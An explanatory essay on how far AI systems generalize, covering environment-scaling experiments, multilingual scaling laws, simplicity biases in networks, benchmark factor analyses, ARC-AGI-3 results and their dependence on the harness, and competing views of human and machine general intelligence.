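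The gains behind the average vary widely across the four tests. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the total gain. A model with no environments has had none of this training at all, so some of the first gain may come from learning how to call tools in the expected format rather than from breadth. Later steps, such as the increase from 100 to 500 environments, are better evidence about breadth.

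*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns at a much smaller scale, with 50, 75 and 85 environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, and the paper suggests that the later environments may overlap with the earlier ones. But the larger first gain does not by itself show that returns were falling, because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment had been equally useful, the first gain would still have been two and a half times the second.

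Which environments one adds can matter as much as how many. *EnvHarness* (2026) tests this without changing the model itself. The method extracts short lists of skills, 15 from 300 environments, which the model looks up when it works on new problems. The model was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software that it has to repair. It scored 52.13 with skills from the benchmark's own unmodified environments and 50.37 with skills from the same number of automatically generated ones. It scored higher than both with skills from environments aimed at its current weaknesses.

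*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. One trained on 25,000 real problems from coding contests. The other trained on 20,000 generated problems of four types, which included working out what a program does and finding inputs that a program would need. The copy trained on generated problems did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on. On new coding problems, it was also more likely to get at least one of ten attempts right.

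These two results conflict on whether generated tasks are as good as real ones. The tests may explain the difference. SWE-bench Verified closely resembles the original environments in the first experiment, so training on those environments had an advantage. The mathematics problems resemble neither set of coding tasks, so variety may have mattered more. We can't be sure, because the coding experiment changed both the source of the problems and the number of types. A cleaner version would compare one type of generated problem with four.

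### What a held-out test can establish

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) expresses the aim of this research in a formula. Let V(E) be how well an agent does in environment E. Training on more tasks inside one environment E₀ improves V(E₀), while training across environments improves the average of V(E) over some distribution p(E). The two values can differ because an agent may do very well in E₀ by relying on rules that hold only there.

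The distribution p(E) weights situations, as the averaging theorems do, but here the experimenters choose the weights by deciding which environments to build. A random held-out sample lets us estimate how well an agent performs across that distribution. Suppose an agent met some standard in all 50 environments drawn at random from a large family. If it failed in more than 6% of the family, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 50. We could therefore be fairly confident that it fails in at most about 6%.

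The same result wouldn't support any figure for environments outside the family. To extend it, we would need a reason to think that those environments resemble the ones in the family, which is an inductive bias of our own. Adding environments makes the family larger, but we would still need such a reason for the environments outside it.

The families also systematically leave out some kinds of situation. Zeng and colleagues need a program that can check every answer, so they often have it create the answer before the problem. For example, it differentiates a function and asks the model to recover the original, or fills in a Sudoku grid and then hides some of the numbers. They leave creative writing, which has no such check, to future work. Each problem also stands alone, so a wrong answer does no lasting damage, and even if a model masters many of these environments, we learn nothing about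 how it would behave near a trap.

Widening the range of tasks is hard work too. Zeng and colleagues tried using language models to write the environments, but found it difficult to keep the questions unambiguous and the checking programs reliable without human help.

### The price of adding languages

Negative transfer is a loss of performance on one task caused by also training on others. The experiments on held-out environments don't measure it. A model trained only on sorting might sort better than one trained on 256 kinds of problem, even if the second was better at everything else.

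Languages are convenient for measuring this drop in performance, because researchers can add them one at a time and score each the same way. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In one group of runs, they trained each model on equal shares of between 4 and 50 languages. They then measured the model's loss in a language, meaning how badly it predicted new text, and compared it with the loss of models trained only on that language.

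Adding languages to a model of fixed size made the loss worse, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Larger models suffered less. Longpre and colleagues summarised the results in a formula for the loss in one language:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text in the language being tested. L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in model size or data removes. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. The second term is the loss from limited model size, which grows with K because the languages share the same parameters. The third term is the loss from limited data. It shrinks slightly as K grows, so text in other languages helps somewhat on average.

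Longpre and colleagues calculate from this law that a model with four times as many languages needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) in total to keep the same loss in each language with the least compute. For example, a model with a billion parameters and eight languages would need 1.4 billion parameters, along with the extra text, to cover 32 languages at the same loss.

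| | 8 languages | 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Training text, all languages | 80 billion tokens | 219 billion tokens |
| Training text per language | 10 billion tokens | 6.9 billion tokens |
| Training computation | 1 | 3.84 |

The last row gives relative computation, assuming it is proportional to parameters times tokens. Four separate models with eight languages each would together need 4 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens and four times the computation of one such model. The single model needs 65% fewer parameters and about 4% less computation to train, but each use takes 40% more computation because every word passes through a larger model.

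The law is consistent with Goldfeder and colleagues' energy argument that greater breadth requires more resources. But quadrupling the number of languages requires an estimated 1.4 times as many parameters, whereas we would expect it to require about four times as many if the languages shared nothing. If we added the 24 languages without enlarging the model or the total amount of text, the losses from limited model size and limited data would each rise by about a sixth. The total loss would rise by less than a sixth, because L∞ would stay the same.

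The calculation assumes enough fresh text in every language. The dataset contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so giving Swahili its 6.9 billion tokens would mean repeating the same text about nine times. Longpre and colleagues left repetition out of this particular law. The law also covers only languages in the training mixture, so it doesn't predict whether training on 32 languages prepares a model for a 33rd.

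### When languages help each other

The results behind this average vary a lot between languages. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on two languages in equal shares and compared them with models trained on only one. Their score is zero if both models need the same amount of text in the target language to reach the same loss, positive if the two-language model needs less, and negative if it needs more. A score of −0.2, for example, means that the two-language model needed 10% more.

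Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script (−0.23), and lower for pairs with different scripts (−0.39). Urdu and Pashto did badly with every other language in the comparison. Whether one language helped another didn't predict whether the second helped the first, except among close relatives. Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred pairs directly and estimated the rest of their 1,444 scores from other training runs, so the individual scores should be treated with some caution.

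These scores can be reconciled with the law, in which training on other languages helps a model learn more from the same amount of text. A model that learns two languages has to fit both into the same number of parameters. The pair scores combine the harm from sharing parameters with the benefit of related text, while the law separates them, so the scores can show a net loss even when the related text helps. The scores also improved as the models grew, as one would expect if a shortage of parameters causes much of the interference.

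In another comparison, Longpre and colleagues took a model already trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages and continued its training in a single language. They also trained a new model of the same size from scratch in that language. The multilingual model was better at first, but the new one overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Earlier training in many languages therefore helped when text in the target language was limited, but was a disadvantage when there was plenty. These token counts leave out the multilingual model's first trillion tokens, which makes sense only if somebody else has already done that training. Longpre and colleagues offer no clear explanation for when the new model moved ahead.

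### Whether ordinary networks favour simple patterns

A network may do well on new tasks partly because of a bias it had before training. Goldblum and colleagues looked at whether networks built for other purposes had a general bias towards simple patterns.

Goldblum and colleagues applied networks designed to recognise images to tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no particular connection, so a design suited to photographs should have no special advantage. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels.

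They also used compression to show that the networks would do well on new rows. If the rows are independent draws from one source, and we can describe a trained network in k bits, then with 99% confidence its error on new rows exceeds its error on the training rows by at most

√((k ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n),

where n is the number of training rows. With 100,000 rows and a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the gap is at most 18.6 percentage points. With a million rows, it is at most 5.9. A network that had memorised 100,000 random yes-or-no labels would typically need about 100,000 bits, and the limit would then be 59 points, which is no use because guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound was informative for the tables because the trained networks compressed well. It holds for any programming language that one fixes before seeing the data, but a badly chosen language would make k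 large.

Other experiments tested language models on sequences of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues defined a small language of formulas and measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was exponentially more likely to produce sequences with short formulas, and its better versions showed a stronger preference. Untrained language models with random parameters also favoured simple sequences, so part of the preference must come from the design of the network and the way engineers choose its starting parameters, though GPT-3 might have learned some of it from its training text.

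Ebtekar and colleagues describe possible causes. One is that, in a network with many units in each layer, an unexpectedly large share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, as Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore more likely to find one of these simpler functions. This agrees with experiments in which networks found by random search did well on new data. Arthur Jacot (2026) proposes another cause, based on a measure of the size of a network's parameters. Under certain assumptions, this measure is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It isn't clear that ordinary training keeps the measure small.

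A learner can favour narrow networks or small circuits without favouring all short programs. A short program can add binary numbers, yet standard networks reportedly failed He and Wu's version of the task. If those networks strongly favoured short programs in general, they should have found this one. Their bias seems broad enough to cover tables, images and simple sequences, but it misses some rules that look very simple to a programmer.

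### Training on the output of random programs

Some researchers try to give a network a broader bias through its training data. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who trained a network to approximate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya's team ran randomly generated programs with a time limit and trained the network to predict their output, using no real-world data.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose three quarters of the programs print 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and the rest print 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After a first 1, the forecast with the lowest average log loss gives another 1 a probability of 75%. If another 1 appears, the right forecast for a third is 100%. A network that minimises its loss on enough of these sequences will learn to make both forecasts without being given the proportions. With a wider variety of random programs, the best forecast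 is a mixture of all of them, in which each program's weight is the probability of generating it. If short programs come up more often, this is close to Solomonoff induction with a time limit.

The network learns to do this within a single sequence. Its parameters are fixed after training, but its forecasts adapt as it reads, much as the mixture of forecasters shifted its weights after each bowl of oatmeal. Two groups have since taken up related ideas. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Aditya Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the generator of programs change along with the network that predicts the programs' output. Peter Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to follow the minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

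These networks can only approximate the ideal. They have limited size and training, the time limit excludes slow programs, and Putnam's construction still applies to any network that always gives a forecast. The choice of programming language also matters, because it determines which programs the generator produces most often. In the small example, reversing the shares of the two programs would lower the forecast after the first 1 from 75% to 25%.

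Ebtekar and colleagues add that the no-free-lunch argument still applies to sequences the network hasn't seen, so training data alone can't explain why a network does well on them. The network must already have favoured a suitable way to continue the pattern. The same reasoning applies to the models that trained on 256 kinds of puzzle. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine how far successful network designs have a nearly universal bias before training. Researchers could train different designs on the same program outputs until they predict those outputs equally well, then compare their forecasts on sequences from a different programming language.

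## What the record of general-purpose systems can show

The same large language models now solve problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. This record covers far more tasks than the experiments that deliberately varied the breadth of training, but unlike them it has no controls. To use it as evidence about untried tasks, we need to know how people chose the tasks they tried.

### From 300 tasks to the next one

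A random sample of tasks can put an upper limit on the failure rate in the pool it came from, as with the 50 held-out environments. If a system succeeds at all 300 tasks in a sample, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at less than about 1% of the pool. A system that failed at 1% of the pool would have a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of succeeding at all 300. For n successes and no failures, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

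The limit applies only to the average over the pool. In a pool of a million tasks, 1% is 10,000 tasks, which could all be of one kind or include the ones where most is at stake. The tasks also have to be drawn independently. If the 300 tasks are ten variations on each of 30 templates, and the system always gets a template's variations all right or all wrong, the 300 successes count as only 30, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

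As before, the limit doesn't cover tasks outside the pool. If the pool covers nine tenths of what people will ask the system to do, and we couldn't draw any tasks from the other tenth, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

We can't avoid this by sampling from all possible situations. An infinite list has no uniform distribution, so someone would have to choose a weighting. In a finite world we could draw uniformly from all the ways to label the untasted bowls, but then every learner would have a 50% chance of getting each label right, and about a 1 in 10^90 chance of getting 300 out of 300. A perfect record is therefore very strong evidence that the tasks came from a more orderly source. It is consistent with the averaging theorems and reflects the choice of tasks as well as the quality of the system.

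Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of any set of tasks. In its 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. That would make the models look worse than they are. But most benchmarks need an answer key, which leaves out tasks that nobody knows how to do.

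### Whether one ability explains the scores

We could predict more from the record if a single ability governed performance on every task. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

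To look for such a component in AI systems, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that each has the same variance. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models. If there are n benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation r, its share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

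With 12 unrelated benchmarks, it is only 8%. With a correlation of 0.79, it is 81%.

In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variation, and all the benchmarks counted positively towards it. A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models scored highly on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

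More recent studies have found larger shares. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (a model counts more than once if it has several reasoning settings). The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component's share was 79.4%. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% across 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with up to three factors above the level expected by chance. These figures are hard to compare because the studies used different benchmarks and models.

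The first component can account for a large share of the variation in models' scores even if no shared ability underlies them. Suppose there are five yearly generations of models, with each generation averaging ten points higher than the last in both law and mathematics. Within a generation, the two scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of five points. Across all the models, the correlation is then 0.89 and the first component accounts for 94% of the variation, even though a model's law score does not help predict how it compares in mathematics with others of its generation.

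Krakauer and Zhu tried to remove this effect. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for Zhu's change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the share may not have fallen. Removing the trend may also remove some of what we want to measure, because later models are more capable.

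Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening, because its share of the variation was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. But the later group has only four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation whatever their scores.

### Why scores rise together

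Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a shared factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although training on that data might also improve other skills.

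Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping collections of web text and that companies optimise for known benchmarks. The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, so similar subject matter explains only a little of the agreement.

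Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that every model has. If they all score zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so the task contributes nothing to any component.

Zhu tested more directly whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. For each of four benchmarks based on professional work or the use of tools, a model's average on the other 11 explained about 77% of the variation in scores. Using three factors instead of the average explained 81%, but the average did better with a different family of prediction methods. This is good evidence that we can estimate how a new model will do on an old benchmark. But the method is fitted to other models' scores on that benchmark, so it can't predict results on a benchmark that nobody has run.

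### Generality without high scores

An average score doesn't show whether a system is general, because the system could be excellent at half the tasks and hopeless at the rest. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) proposed separating generality from ability. He calls an agent general if it has similar success across a wide range of tasks, so an agent that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything. A learner that scores 0.5 in each of three situations is therefore more general than one that scores 0.9 in two of them and 0.1 in the third, although the first learner's average is lower.

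Hernández-Orallo wants to measure the unevenness of an agent's scores separately from its ability, and he shows that variance, the obvious measure, mixes the two. Doubling scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3 quadruples their variance without changing the pattern. If every task is pass or fail, an agent that passes a share p of them has a variance of p(1 − p), so its ability completely determines the variance.

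He therefore looked at correlations between tasks across 23 programs from a 2015 video game competition, which used unfamiliar games to discourage specialisation. The 49 games had five levels each, making 245 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, so success at one was a poor guide to success at another. There was no clear sign that tasks correlated more strongly among the better programs.

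Zhu's figure of 0.79 suggests that language models' scores on different tasks are much more strongly correlated than those programs' scores were. But a correlation describes a group, and each model's abilities can still be very uneven. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 in coding and 20, 10 and 0 in poetry. The correlation is 1, yet every model is far better at coding. To learn whether one system is general, we have to compare its own scores on tasks of similar difficulty, and someone has to decide which tasks those are.

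### Games built to be unfamiliar

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on, but notes that outsiders don't know what would be unusual for the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an attempt to build such a benchmark from 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

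The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. In practice, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient. If two games each need 1,000 lines of code and have 900 lines in common, a joint solution takes 1,100 lines, which is only 45% shorter than 2,000, so both games pass.

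They also kept 110 of the games private and made them deliberately different from the 25 public ones, because secrecy alone had not kept the foundation's earlier puzzles new to models. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned the code, which suggests that its training covered similar material. A company can also generate millions of imitation puzzles and train a model on them, so that a secret puzzle is no longer very new to the model.

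A model's score on each level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to its own, squared, with a cap for very fast solutions. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

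When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on a set of 55 private games, according to the foundation's April figures. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness (the software that shows the model each frame and passes back its moves). Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

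The rise to 62.7% took less than six months, so the low scores in March were not evidence of a lasting limit. On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer. The March scores are also a problem for arguments that rely on a general factor, because leading models that did well on many other benchmarks could barely play these games.

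The cause of the rise is harder to identify. Developers had months to study the public games and could have trained models on imitations of them. The scores don't show whether OpenAI did. For this reason, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) treats near-perfect results on the 25 public games as evidence about those games only. Astra's scores are better evidence of transfer because they come from private games with different mechanics.

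Astra's score of 99.9% means it must have finished all 55 games. The last level of a five-level game counts for a third of that game's score, so leaving it unsolved in one game would have cost 0.6 percentage points overall. If the games were a random sample of those this studio might produce, the earlier statistics would let us say with 95% confidence that Astra's failure rate on such games is below about 5.3%. Even that limit is somewhat generous, because 99.9% was the best result from six reasoning settings, and the others scored between 96.7% and 98.6%.

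The limit doesn't extend to other kinds of task. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Some of the games also have an undo button, so they are a poor guide to how an agent would handle mistakes it can't reverse.

### What the harness changed

On the standard harness, the model has to write down any information it will need later. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long records. Astra scored 96.7% on this harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard one at maximum effort.

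OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its ordinary products, and the settings contain no strategies for the games.

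The gap therefore shows that a model that can learn an unfamiliar task may still fail at it because it loses track of what it has learned. A good record also belongs to a model together with its memory system, so someone who uses the same model with a different memory system can't assume the same results. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, a comparison that mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the set-up.

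A newer model may also be worse at some things. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi considers Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, intelligent but says it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one user's impression, but a single capability score could easily hide such a change.

### Specialists on the same tasks

The ARC games also allow a small comparison between general and specialised systems. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from a team at Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness helped only where its strategy suited the game. Astra later finished all 55 games in the private set with general-purpose memory settings. Because Astra is a stronger model, this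 result doesn't show how much a specialised harness would have added.

Small specialised systems can perform well for the resources they use. NVARC, a system from an NVIDIA team, won the 2025 competition on the foundation's previous set of puzzles with a score of 24%. It used a model with only four billion parameters, trained on artificial puzzles and then trained further during the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that the competition limited the entrants' resources. If we compared NVARC with a much larger general model, we couldn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size and computing power.

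Epoch AI mentions examples on both sides from the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict the next word, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

A general system can also write its own specialised programs. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For one maze-like game, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting guards and avoiding patrols. A commenter on Armstrong's post had proposed something similar.

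This breadth is expensive. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Two readings of the human case

People are the usual example of general intelligence, and their record has the same gap between tested and untested tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who think they are general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Evolution made them good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and planning. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only by comparison with other people. Many animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation.

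Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks draw the opposite conclusion from similar facts in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson, who described it for the University of California, they define general intelligence as breadth across many fields and strong performance within them. It need not be perfect or universal. They don't count it against human intelligence that people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

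They support this with increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, and the second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and advanced problem-solving in several fields. They think current models have reached both. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which they don't treat as necessary because few people make them.

Goldfeder and colleagues would call this circular, because it uses people to define generality and then concludes that people have it. The objection is fair if "general" has to mean "universal", but Chen and colleagues explicitly reject that meaning. The two groups could agree on which tasks people and machines can do and still disagree about what "general" means.

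People's ability to play chess and write programs shows that a finite learner can go well beyond the tasks that shaped it. These examples don't show how far, because people mostly attempt things they have some hope of doing, and we remember the successes. LeCun's count of possible functions, most of which have no pattern, doesn't settle how far a learner can go either.

Comparing people with other learners is a more promising way to find the gaps. Chess programs exposed one in human ability, and the March results on ARC-AGI-3 exposed one in machines. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so one scale of difficulty doesn't fit both. But the foundation kept only ARC-AGI-3 games that at least two people had finished, so nobody can use them to find a task that defeats both people and machines.
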